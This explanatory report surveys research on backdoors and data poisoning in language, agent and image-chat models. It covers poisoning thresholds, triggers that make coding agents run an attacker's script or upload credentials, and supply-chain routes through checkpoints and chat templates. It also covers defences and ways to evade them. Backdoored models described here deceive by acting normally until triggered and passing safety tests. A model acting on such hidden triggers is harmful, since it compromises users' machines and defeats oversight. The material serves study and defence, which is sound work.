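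The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, the "Chinchilla" ratio commonly used to get the best model from a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which gave eight combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained every version with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

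They measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when a text consists of improbable tokens. For a text of $n$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i\right)$$

If every token had a probability of 1 in 200, the perplexity would be 200. The researchers had each model continue 300 text excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then noticeably worse.

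Regardless of model size, the attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 or 500, raising perplexity by more than 200 when the trigger was present at the end of training. The effect of 250 documents was somewhat uneven, with Anthropic's own account of the study showing a rise of about 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400 to 500 for the others. With 500 documents, the results for the four sizes were hard to tell apart.

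According to the same account, the backdoor began to appear in the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models, as rising perplexity, after they had seen about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, so the runs with 100 may have had slightly too few. The smallest model needed about 150 to 250. This is consistent with larger models learning from fewer examples, though the difference is small.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The last column below gives the number of documents an attacker would need if the poison had to make up the same share of each dataset as it did for the smallest model.

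| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a constant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

A budget of 0.1%, as in Zhang and colleagues' main experiments, would mean about 155,000 such documents for the largest model.

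### Changing only the amount of clean data

In most of these runs, the model and its dataset grew together, so larger models' faster learning could have offset the dilution of the poisoned documents. The extra runs with half and double the data help separate these effects. For a given model size, the backdoor appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents across that fourfold range of clean text.

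Souly and colleagues also tested Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters and published checkpoints from throughout its training. They resumed training from a checkpoint and varied the poisoned share over a wider range, from 0.1% to 5%. The new backdoor made the model switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. Its success rate depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and their share made little difference.

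Souly and colleagues also resumed training from early, middle and late checkpoints at the same learning rate. The backdoor worked well after four fully poisoned batches, however much clean text the model had already been trained on. But each batch held 1,024 examples, so this took about 4,100 poisoned examples, far more than 250. Attacks generally needed more examples when the poison was concentrated in fewer batches. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, so packing many examples into one update wastes some of them.

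The pattern also held in fine-tuning. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how much poison the attack needed. For a German-switching backdoor in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80%, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The researchers fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5 results, with $n$ for the size of the dataset and $\beta$ for the number of poisoned examples:

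$$\text{attack success rate} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

This formula implies that the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% success rate is nearly constant, rising only about 17% when the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. If the attacker had to poison a fixed percentage of the dataset, the number would rise a hundredfold. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so the 17% is only a rough guide. The learning rate mattered much more than the size of the dataset. Raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

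In *SilentCall*, a separate team (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with a more complicated behaviour, using 161 fine-tuning experiments on a 4-billion-parameter model. Their backdoor made the model upload the user's credentials when the system date was in 2026. It never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up nearly half of the data, and it became common from about 1,000. The proportion of poisoned examples did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When they outnumbered clean ones, the model often uploaded the credentials without the trigger.

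The percentage of poisoned data still seems to be the right measure for general damage. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), the loss of quality on ordinary text rises approximately as a power of the poisoned share. One likely reason backdoors differ is that ordinary text almost never contains their triggers, so training on more of it does little to make the model unlearn the response. Clean text does directly counteract a general loss of quality.

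### What later clean training removes

Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the attack's success rate slowly fell. How quickly it fell depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data, but they tested only three mixtures and drew no general rule. The Llama backdoor faded almost completely when all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning and 100,000 clean examples followed.

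Soon after poisoning, Pythia sometimes switched to German when given phrases that only resembled the trigger. Further clean training quickly corrected those mistakes, while the real trigger kept much of its effect. This would help an attacker, because a tester would be less likely to find the backdoor by accident.

The researchers then trained the models to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training. This cut the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero in Pythia, and 100 such examples brought it below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. However, these examples directly countered the hidden behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does can't choose examples to counter it.

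Zhang and colleagues used more ordinary post-training, fine-tuning their models on helpful and safe answers and then training them on pairs of better and worse answers. Their gibberish backdoor survived both stages, even when poison made up only 0.001% of the pretraining data. A backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests did not measurably survive. This may be because safety training teaches models to refuse such requests but contains nothing about gibberish after a strange word. The researchers also suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn the harder behaviour in the first place.

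Clean post-training sometimes makes a backdoor stronger. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) found in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* that reinforcement learning made a nearly dormant backdoor behaviour frequent when that behaviour earned the model higher rewards.

### A backdoor that runs commands

A poisoned agent could give an attacker control of a computer. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could achieve this through pretraining data alone. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, then turned each into an agent that writes terminal commands. The backdoor made the agent write a command that downloads a script from the attacker's web address and runs it. The attacker could change the script at any time without poisoning the model again.

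The researchers compared two kinds of poisoned text. One imitated conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. The other stated the same rule in ordinary technical prose, such as a note about a software change. They also tried two triggers, the first of which was a rare string of ten unusual punctuation marks that an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The second was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which a user at Anthropic might type without the attacker's help.

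Poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining text, and all the post-training data was clean. Post-training consisted of fine-tuning on about 150,000 examples, preference training on about 9,400 pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks, but it didn't remove the backdoor. With the prose documents and the file-path trigger, the attack's success rate on the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 30.2% straight after pretraining, when the model had not yet learned the chat format used in the test. The rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning and 92.7% at the end of post-training. With the imitation conversations, the final rate was only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations can overwrite a pattern of replying but don't correct what the model has learned as a fact.

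The backdoor was also hard to notice, because the poisoned agents never wrote the attacker's command in response to a standard set of terminal requests and performed about as well on them as an unpoisoned model. The file-path trigger worked equally well on paths that were not in the poisoned documents.

The 92.7% needs some explanation, because it counts a prompt as a success if the command appears in any of 32 attempts. If every prompt had the same chance $p$ of producing the command on each attempt, then

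$$1-(1-p)^{32}=0.927$$

and $p$ would be about 8%. But Hu and colleagues also measured the rate per attempt, and it was 50.9%. Prompts clearly differ: many produce the command on most attempts, while some rarely or never do. If every prompt had a 50.9% chance, practically all of them would have succeeded at least once in 32 attempts, yet 7.3% did not. For a user whose request contains such a path, the risk on a single attempt is therefore about even on average.

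| Trigger | Parameters | Command in at least one of 32 attempts | Command per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The figures are averages over three runs with the prose documents. Larger models were more susceptible to both triggers, even though all three sizes trained on the same 100 billion tokens with the same share of poison. But individual runs varied widely. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger, the success rate over 32 attempts ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

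The trend is less clear when larger models are also trained on more clean text, as they are in practice. Hu and colleagues ran a few such tests with the rare string and 50,000 poisoned documents. Over 32 attempts, the success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. The rate did not rise steadily with size, but each figure comes from a single run, so chance could account for much of the difference.

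In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that poisoning persisted less in larger models, the opposite of Hu and colleagues' result. They poisoned models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters to make them favour one company over another. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%. The larger models had even been trained on more poison, because Graf and colleagues kept its share constant as the datasets grew. This attack had no trigger, so it may respond differently to post-training, and the models were mostly smaller than Hu and colleagues'. The two studies leave it unclear whether larger models retain the effects of poisoning better.

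### Would 250 documents be enough for a frontier model?

*Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, the AI Security Institute's announcement of Souly and colleagues' results, says they suggest that poisoning may be easier than people had believed. Anthropic added that nobody yet knows whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours.

In a dataset of 10 trillion tokens, Souly and colleagues' 250 documents would make up 0.0000042%, nearly forty times less than the smallest share that worked in their experiments. But in the fine-tuning experiments, the number of poisoned examples needed hardly changed when the dataset grew a hundredfold. A simple backdoor would therefore probably still need far less poison in a frontier model than if the required percentage were fixed. The exact number is harder to predict, especially since developers increasingly add a stage between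 pretraining and post-training that uses more high-quality text. Hu and colleagues note that nobody knows how well poison survives this stage.

The planted behaviour is a bigger obstacle to generalising the result. When Hu and colleagues used 250 documents, their command backdoor had a success rate of 0.0% after post-training at every model size. The comparison is slightly unfair because their documents averaged only about 200 tokens, for a total of about 50,000 poisoned tokens, an eighth of what Souly and colleagues used. Their test with 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, is closer. In that test, the rare string made the 4-billion-parameter model produce the command at least once in 32 attempts for 1.4% of prompts, and in 0.07% of single attempts. The command backdoor therefore barely worked in a finished agent, even with an amount of poisoned text that reliably makes a pretrained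 model produce gibberish.

Because of these differences in length, the number of documents may also not be the right measure. The results for gibberish agree fairly well when measured in tokens. Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 168,000 tokens of poison and worked with 420,000. Zhang and colleagues' attack was clearly effective from 1 million tokens but not at 100,000, although their poisoned conversations were much shorter. Anthropic points out that an attacker who could be sure of getting one page into the data could make it longer. It is unknown whether one enormous page would work as well as 250 separate ones, and the Pythia experiments suggest that poison works better when spread out.

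An attacker also has to get the documents into the dataset. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that a comment posted on a web page ends up in a language model's training data. Of the pages they sampled, 3.4% had comment sections. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters. The product of these rates is about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the data. Automated posting makes this feasible. But the test comments averaged fewer than 40 words, so 250 of them would contain far less poisoned text than Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

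Random gibberish is also one of the easier kinds of poison to remove. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this removed the signal from gibberish attacks, but about two-thirds of the false or biased claims written in natural language survived. An attacker would therefore have a better chance with ordinary-looking prose, which also worked best for Hu and colleagues.

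## Hidden triggers in models that answer questions about images

An image chat model takes a picture and a question together, so an attacker can put a trigger in either one or split it between them. Earlier studies each tested a few of these options and made different assumptions about what the attacker controls. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark from Fudan University, Singapore Management University and the University of Melbourne, tested twelve attacks with the same fine-tuning process. With little poisoned data, words in the question were far more reliable triggers than small marks in the picture. When the researchers trained a word and a mark as a joint trigger, the word alone activated the backdoor.

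### Twelve attacks and five planted behaviours

The researchers fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, on about 20,000 clean examples: captions, questions about photographs and longer dialogues. They updated the language model and the projection layer but froze the image encoder, as developers often do. A poisoning rate of 1% meant about 200 poisoned examples, and 5% meant about 1,000. These rates are far higher than in the web-scale attacks, but this attacker only has to contribute to a small fine-tuning set, and producing 200 examples takes little work.

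Each example has an image $I$, an instruction $x$ and a response $y$. With $D_c$ for the clean examples and $D_b$ for the poisoned ones, training minimises

$$\sum_{(I,x,y)\in D_c} L(I,x,y) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{(I,x,y)\in D_b} L(I,x,y), \qquad L(I,x,y) = -\ln p(y \mid x, I)$$

The loss $L$ is small when the model gives the listed response a high probability. The two terms hardly conflict, because the clean examples don't contain the trigger. Someone who can only poison the data has no say over the training procedure, so $\lambda$ is 1 and a poisoned example counts as much as any other. An attacker who runs the training can raise $\lambda$ or use a different loss for the poisoned examples. (*BackdoorVLM* writes the two terms as averages. In that form, ordinary training at 1% poisoning corresponds to a weight of about 0.01, because there are a hundred times as many clean examples.)

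The attacks tried to make the model do one of five things: give a fixed refusal, add the attacker's phrase to the end of a normal answer, comply with a harmful request, call a car a banana, or answer as if the picture were the *Mona Lisa*. The text triggers included an invented word, "BadMagic", and an innocent sentence about having watched a 3D movie. The image triggers ranged from a 30-by-30-pixel patch of random noise to a faint Hello Kitty picture blended over the whole image. Four attacks combined a text trigger with an image trigger.

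### Results with 1% poisoned data

The table gives attack success rates at 1% poisoning, with LLaVA first and Qwen second.

| Trigger | Refusal | Added phrase | Harmful request | Banana | *Mona Lisa* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 100% / 99.9% | 100% / 100% | 99.7% / 100% | 73.0% / 77.5% | 98.4% / 99.0% |
| Noise patch | 0% / 5.2% | 0% / 0% | 32.3% / 37.2% | 17.1% / 19.9% | 0.6% / 3.0% |
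| Blended picture | 97.3% / 64.3% | 93.5% / 29.9% | 95.4% / 69.0% | 70.2% / 36.3% | 93.8% / 72.2% |

With the patch, the models complied with harmful requests 32.3% and 37.2% of the time, but they already complied 26.1% and 15.4% of the time without it, so the patch was even less effective than its row suggests. Regular stripes across the image also mostly failed, working 0% and 14% of the time on refusal. Replacing the user's image with one particular picture worked 99.9% and 94.9% of the time on refusal, but an attacker then has to get that exact picture into the conversation.

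The researchers suggest that models learn changes over a large area more easily than a patch. This fits the results for the blended picture but not for the stripes, which also cover the whole image. The blended picture was much less reliable in Qwen than in LLaVA, so a trigger's success rate in one model is a poor predictor of its success rate in another.

Replacing "car" with "banana" in the model's answers was the hardest behaviour to plant, even with a text trigger. The model has to change one word and leave the rest of the answer intact, whereas a refusal is the same sentence every time.

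The backdoored models performed almost as well as the originals in ordinary use. LLaVA's score on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, fell from 76.7 to about 75.2, and Qwen's fell from 83.1 to about 81.7. The backdoors may not have caused these drops, because the comparison is with the original models before any fine-tuning, and the models in which the patch failed dropped just as much.

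In one respect a backdoored model looked better than the original. Without a trigger, the original LLaVA complied with 35.6% of the harmful requests, while the version with the word backdoor complied with none. To keep the behaviour tied to the trigger, the researchers had included refusals of harmful requests that lacked it. A customer who ran an ordinary safety test would therefore prefer the backdoored model. (The test counts an answer as compliant if it opens with a set phrase such as "Sure, here is", so it doesn't measure how harmful the rest is.)

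### Why the word is enough

Models trained to refuse when they saw a joint trigger learned to respond to its text alone. In one attack, every poisoned example contained both "BadMagic" and the noise patch. LLaVA then gave the fixed refusal 100% of the time when the word was present, with or without the patch, and never when only the patch was present. All three joint attacks tested on refusal gave this result in both models, within a fraction of a percentage point. The image made more difference in tasks that depend on what the picture shows. For the banana swap, one joint trigger succeeded 62.5% of the time in LLaVA, compared with 47.7% for its text part alone.

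Anyone who typed the trigger word would make the model refuse, whatever the picture, so an attacker who wanted a narrow trigger would have failed here. Every poisoned example contained both the word and the visual trigger, so "refuse when the word appears" fitted the training data as well as "refuse when both appear".

The loss function explains why training stops there. For a single token to which the model gives probability $p$, the loss is $-\ln p$, and the upward push on that token's score is $1-p$. Once the word alone has raised the probability of the attacker's response from 50% to 99%, the push has fallen from 0.5 to 0.01, and the poisoned examples do little to teach the model about the patch. Training for up to five passes through the data, instead of the two used in the main tests, left the word-and-patch backdoor just as dependent on the word.

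*BackdoorVLM* concludes that these models give priority to language. That may be right, but the word-and-patch test favors the word, because the models could barely learn the patch on its own at this poisoning rate. A fairer test would pair a word with the blended Hello Kitty picture, which works well alone in LLaVA, but the benchmark doesn't include that pairing.

The researchers also tried adding counterexamples. For each poisoned example they made two more, one with only the text trigger and one with only the image trigger, both with normal answers. These are the results for refusal:

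| Joint trigger | Model | Text alone, before | Text alone, after | Both parts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word and noise patch | LLaVA | 100% | 79.1% | 81.7% |
| Word and noise patch | Qwen | 99.8% | 9.8% | 93.6% |
| Letter string and optimised patch | LLaVA | 100% | 9.3% | 98.8% |
| Letter string and optimised patch | Qwen | 100% | 5.8% | 98.4% |
| Symbols around words and blended pattern | LLaVA | 100% | 80.0% | 92.8% |
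| Symbols around words and blended pattern | Qwen | 100% | 7.3% | 100% |

The text alone still worked better than the image alone, whose success rate stayed at or near zero. More worryingly, in four of the six cases the counterexamples produced a joint trigger that needed both parts and worked more than 93% of the time. Text therefore seems to dominate largely because of how the attacker builds the data. A careful attacker can overcome this with a few hundred extra examples, and a tester who tried the right word with the wrong picture would then usually see nothing unusual.

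### Patches at 5% poisoning

With 1,000 poisoned examples instead of 200, the patch worked. The researchers repeated the attack on LLaVA while training different parts of the model:

| Parts trained | Refusal | Added phrase | Harmful request | Banana | *Mona Lisa* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | 99.8% | 86.8% | 97.1% | 41.4% | 85.6% |
| Language model | 99.6% | 91.6% | 97.1% | 64.0% | 45.7% |
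| Language model and projection layer | 99.3% | 95.5% | 97.1% | 64.8% | 59.5% |
| Everything | 99.9% | 100% | 99.7% | 77.1% | 98.4% |

In the second row, the image encoder and projection layer kept their original weights, so the features they passed on must already have contained enough information to identify the patch. The attack therefore failed at 1% because the model didn't learn the link from so few examples, not because the encoder filters out small patches. Freezing the encoder is no defence. More passes over the same 1% of poisoned data also raised the patch's success rate for behaviours such as refusal, though not reliably for those that depend on the picture's content.

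Other teams have found quite different thresholds. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, fine-tuned only LLaVA's projection layer on 3,000 examples, using a patch of the same size, always in the upper left corner. According to the paper's appendix, the attack succeeded 100% of the time when 1% of the examples (30) were poisoned, and never at 0.1%.

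*Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (Zhong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in which 250 poisoned examples were added to 5,000 clean ones. A white square in a fixed corner triggered the backdoor less than 3% of the time in all four models tested. Placed at random, the same square worked about 80% of the time in Qwen2-VL-7B after training on one set of questions, but less than 1% of the time after training on another. Whether a model learns to respond to a small patch seems to depend on details of the training run that an attacker can't fully predict, so one run in which the patch fails is weak evidence that it will fail in others.

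### Mismatches, frequencies and generated images

Defenders can search for triggers such as a patch in the picture or an odd word in the question. Zhong and colleagues wanted a trigger with no unusual content in either, so they used a mismatch between the two. If the picture shows a cat in a tie and the user asks what colour tie the dog is wearing, the backdoored model answers "Bomb". It answers normally when the question fits the picture.

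To build the poisoned examples, they changed a colour or an object in the question, or edited the picture. They kept an example only if at least two of three other vision-language models agreed that what the question mentioned was absent from the picture. At 5% poisoning, changed questions triggered the backdoor more than 99% of the time in all four models, and edited pictures did so 91% to 99% of the time.

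These rates overstate how often a single mismatch works. For each picture, Zhong and colleagues tried several mismatches and counted a success if any of them worked. If each of five mismatches had an independent 50% chance of working, the reported rate would be $1-0.5^5$, or about 97%. The models also hadn't learned to detect mismatches in general. Those trained on wrong colours seldom reacted to wrong objects, and vice versa, with success rates of about 1% to 21%. Some models also gave the attacker's answer when the question matched the picture. At 2% poisoning, one LLaVA model did this for 6.8% of matching colour questions. Adding correctly matched examples to the training data greatly reduced such errors.

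Unlike the patch, the mismatch trigger can be activated by users' own mistakes. A colour-blind person, or a child who calls a bus a car, could set off the backdoor. Instructing the model to avoid misleading questions had no effect, and fine-tuning on 500 clean examples lowered the attack's success rate by at most about ten percentage points.

Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan (2026), in *FreqDoor*, hide the trigger in the image's frequencies. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its peaks fall). The phases carry most of the information about shapes, so the attack leaves them alone. In a chosen band of frequencies, it mixes the image's amplitude $A$ with the amplitude $A_s$ of some other picture:

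$$A' = (1-\alpha)A + \alpha A_s$$

A small $\alpha$ makes the change hard to see. On VQAv2 questions, the trigger worked 99.6% of the time in BLIP-2, 92.4% in InstructBLIP and 79.6% in a version of LLaVA. But the attacker poisoned 40% of the training data and controlled the training. The result therefore applies to someone who releases a finished checkpoint. It doesn't contradict *BackdoorVLM*, where a striped trigger that also relies on frequency worked poorly with 1% of the data poisoned.

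Blurring an image can weaken such a trigger by removing fine detail, but the effect varied between models. In LLaVA, it cut the success rate for captions on one dataset from 98.4% to 8.5%, while InstructBLIP still produced the attacker's text 75.9% of the time. Detectors' results also varied. Beatrix, which looks for unusual correlations inside the model, ranked a triggered image as more suspicious than a clean one 99% of the time in BLIP-2 and 58% in LLaVA, compared with 50% for random guessing.

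Triggers can also be physical objects. Prodhan and colleagues describe BadVLMDriver, an earlier attack on driving models in which a particular object in the scene activates the backdoor.

Some newer models generate pictures as well as text, one token at a time in a single sequence. In *Token by Token, Compromised*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) used this to build a two-step attack. An ordinary word in a request, such as "proud", makes the model draw a picture containing the attacker's symbol, and the symbol then makes it write the attacker's message underneath. The model learns the two steps separately, from some poisoned examples that pair the word with the picture and others that pair the picture with the message.

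At 1% poisoning, the model Janus-Pro included the attacker's content in both the picture and the text in 63.1% of outputs on average, ranging from 20.3% to 90.3% across three word-symbol pairs. When the researchers linked the word to the message directly rather than through the picture, the 90.3% rate fell to 22.7%. The image was the more effective trigger here, even though text dominates when a user supplies both. Braun and colleagues attribute this to the many image tokens between the word and the message, which dilute the word's effect.

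Developers can also weaken the chain by training on each pair in both directions, because the model then has to predict the original request from the poisoned picture in some examples and the attacker's message in others. In a second model, Liquid, this cut joint success from 57.2% to 2.4% for one trigger and from 28.3% to 7.8% for another. This training breaks the link between the two outputs, but a backdoor that affects only one of them could remain.

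### Removing the image tokens that draw attention

A company that has bought or downloaded a model may be unable to retrain it, so some defences check each input while the model runs. CleanSight, by Zhang and colleagues, does this using attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on every other token. In the middle layers, a normal image chat model gives the image much less attention than the question. In a backdoored model, an image with a trigger reverses this, and the extra attention goes to the tokens that contain the trigger.

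Zhang and colleagues tested whether this shift in attention causes the behaviour. When they evened out attention across the image tokens, the backdoor in LLaVA stopped working, even though the trigger's pixels were all still in place. Altering the pixels had much less effect.

For each head in three middle layers, CleanSight computes the ratio

$$s = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{image}} a_j}{\sum_{j \in \text{question}} a_j}$$

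where $a_j$ is the attention that the latest token gives to token $j$. It compares the ratios with their means $\mu_i$ and standard deviations $\sigma_i$ on 200 clean examples:

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_i \left(\frac{s_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2}$$

If a head usually has a ratio of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a ratio of 1.5 is ten standard deviations away and adds 100 to the sum. If $d$ is higher than it is for 99% of the clean examples, CleanSight treats the input as triggered. It then blocks every image token that receives more than 0.0001 of at least one head's attention, so that later layers do not use those tokens.

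That cutoff is very low. If LLaVA's 576 image tokens shared a fifth of the attention equally, each would get about 0.00035, so CleanSight probably discards most of a flagged image. The model can often still answer, apparently because earlier layers have already passed on much of the image's information. Pruning every input, including clean ones, lowered the VQAv2 score only from 62.6 to 52.5.

Across six kinds of image trigger and four datasets, CleanSight cut attack success rates from above 90% to below 5%. With the best earlier method, which cleans up the pixels, the patch trigger still worked 80.5% of the time on VQAv2. CleanSight lowered scores on clean inputs only slightly on VQAv2, but by 4 to 13 points in four of the six tests on OK-VQA, whose questions need outside knowledge. It also reduced the attack success rate from 100% to zero in Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters.

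Most of these tests used data that was half poisoned, which might make the attention shift easier to spot. But even when only 1% of the data was poisoned, no attack succeeded more than 2.7% of the time after the defence.

The appendix also describes attackers who know how CleanSight works. They added penalties during training to keep the attention ratios normal, to keep $d$ normal, or to spread attention evenly over the image. The highest remaining attack success rate was 7.4%. Zhang and colleagues argue that a backdoor has to redirect attention, and that attackers can't hide this without disabling the backdoor. The evidence is too weak to establish this. CleanSight still flagged at least 92% of the triggered inputs, so the penalties had evidently failed to make attention look normal. A stronger penalty or a different training method might work better.

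### Scrambling the question

*Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model*, by Rong, Huang and colleagues, starts from the same shift in attention but doesn't require looking inside the model. If a trigger in the picture determines the answer, the question has little effect on it. The paper's method, Trap on Text, replaces every token of the question with a random one, runs the model again and compares the two answers.

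It makes two checks. It first looks for a phrase of some minimum length that occurs in both answers. If there is one, it compares how confident the model was each time, using the entropy of its predictions. For a token whose possible values have probabilities $p_i$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

which is near zero when the model is sure and grows as the probability spreads over more options. A normal model becomes much less certain when the question turns into nonsense. If the average entropy barely changes, Trap on Text flags the input.

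Rong and colleagues tested the method on LLaVA and InternVL2.5, with 10% of the training data poisoned. The attack's success rates fell from above 91% to 0.3% or less, and accuracy on clean questions barely changed. At 1% poisoning, the patch still triggered the attack 4.8% of the time. Unlike CleanSight, the method needs no clean reference data. However, it needs a second run of the model for each question and the probabilities behind each answer, which a paid service may not provide.

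The clean questions came from science and diagram problems, where the answer depends heavily on what the user asks. Caption requests might be harder to check, since a model could describe the picture in similar words regardless of the prompt. How well such checks work can also vary between models. STRIP, an older detector, overlays other pictures on the input and looks for answers that stay the same. Prodhan and colleagues found that it ranked triggered images as more suspicious than clean ones 87% of the time in BLIP-2 but only 43% in LLaVA, which is worse than guessing.

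Rong and colleagues also tested their defence against two attacks designed to evade it. The first used a patch as the trigger and trained the model to refuse in varied wording. The defence cut its success rate from 97.7% to 3.8%. The second required both a patch and the word "banana" in the question. The defence cut its success rate from 32.0% to 4.5%, but this is a poor test because the attack failed about two-thirds of the time even without the defence.

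The joint triggers in *BackdoorVLM* would be a harder test for both defenses, because the text alone activated the backdoor nearly every time. Trap on Text scrambles the question, which deletes the trigger word, so the second answer should be normal. The method would probably then classify the input as clean because the answer changed. CleanSight checks whether attention shifts from the question to the picture, and there is no obvious reason a trigger word in the question would cause that shift. Neither team tested text-only triggers, which worked best with little poisoned data.

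## Backdoors inherited from downloaded models

The strongest version of BadCLIP++ and the frequency trigger in FreqDoor both required the attacker to control training. Outsiders cannot control a large developer's training run, but they can download an open model, add a backdoor and publish the result. Anyone who uses that checkpoint then inherits the backdoor, even if they never use poisoned data themselves.

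### How a checkpoint reaches a product

Developers publish model checkpoints on hubs such as Hugging Face, which hosts more than a million models. Other people fine-tune these checkpoints for narrower tasks or compress them to run on cheaper hardware, then upload their own versions. Companies build these versions into products, and their customers seldom know which version they are using. Because each version starts from the weights of the one before, a backdoor can pass from the original checkpoint to the final product. Fine-tuning on clean data does not reliably remove it, as Hu and colleagues found with poisoned pretraining data.

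An agent combines model weights with other parts, often from different suppliers. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists model checkpoints, software packages, prompt templates and training datasets as possible entry points for an attacker. *Kerkoporta* (2026) tested backdoored Qwen3.5 models inside Claude Code, Codex and Pi, three programs that let a model read files, edit code and run commands. A user can therefore run a stranger's weights inside a well-known company's program.

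### Code in the file and behaviour in the weights

Some model file formats can carry code that runs as soon as someone loads the file. This is ordinary malware, and a scanner can look for it as in any other download. Formats that store only numbers prevent this. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a count by the security company JFrog, which found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face.

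A backdoor in a model's weights is what Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls a learned conditional instruction, and it contains no code to find. The altered file holds the same kind of numbers in the same layout as a clean one. Loading it does nothing unusual, and the harm comes later, from the model's output. Trend Micro considers code scanners and software bills of materials (inventories of a program's components) poorly suited to such backdoors. Scanners built for the purpose have to examine the model's behaviour or its weights.

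A downloaded model can also come with a harmful chat template, the text file that arranges instructions and messages into the single prompt the model reads. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026), researchers altered the template of CodeScout-14B, a coding model for the open-source agent OpenHands. When a developer used a certain everyday phrase, the template silently added an instruction for the agent to put a link to the attacker's script in the web app it was building. The attack captured credentials, including one that gave access to the developer's programming environment. In five trials without the phrase, the agent built normal apps. The attack did not change the model's weights, so inspecting them would not have revealed it, but a person can open the template and read it.

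### Coding agents as the target

A hidden behaviour can do much more damage in a coding agent than in a chat model, because the agent can run bad code as well as write it. Trent (2026) notes in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that the agent runs this code with the developer's own privileges and sometimes with no human review.

In November 2026, Microsoft's security researchers and its AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, described how attackers can hijack coding agents through the post-training supply chain (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026, *Trained to betray*). Both a poisoned dataset and a poisoned checkpoint can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on someone else's computer.

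A developer who fine-tunes on a poisoned dataset can at least search the examples, and the backdoor has to survive whatever else the developer trains on. Someone who downloads a poisoned checkpoint never sees the examples, and the attacker could make sure the backdoor worked before publishing the checkpoint.

AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* demonstrates how a model checkpoint can carry a backdoor, using five open-weight models with different architectures. The researcher gave each model a backdoor that needs no unusual trigger word, using LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. The models behaved normally on every other task the researcher tried, but whenever a user asked for a change to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, they included potentially malicious code in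 the change. Few companies would test for this, and the people most likely to trigger it are kernel developers, whose code runs on a very large number of machines.

### Under $100 and about an hour

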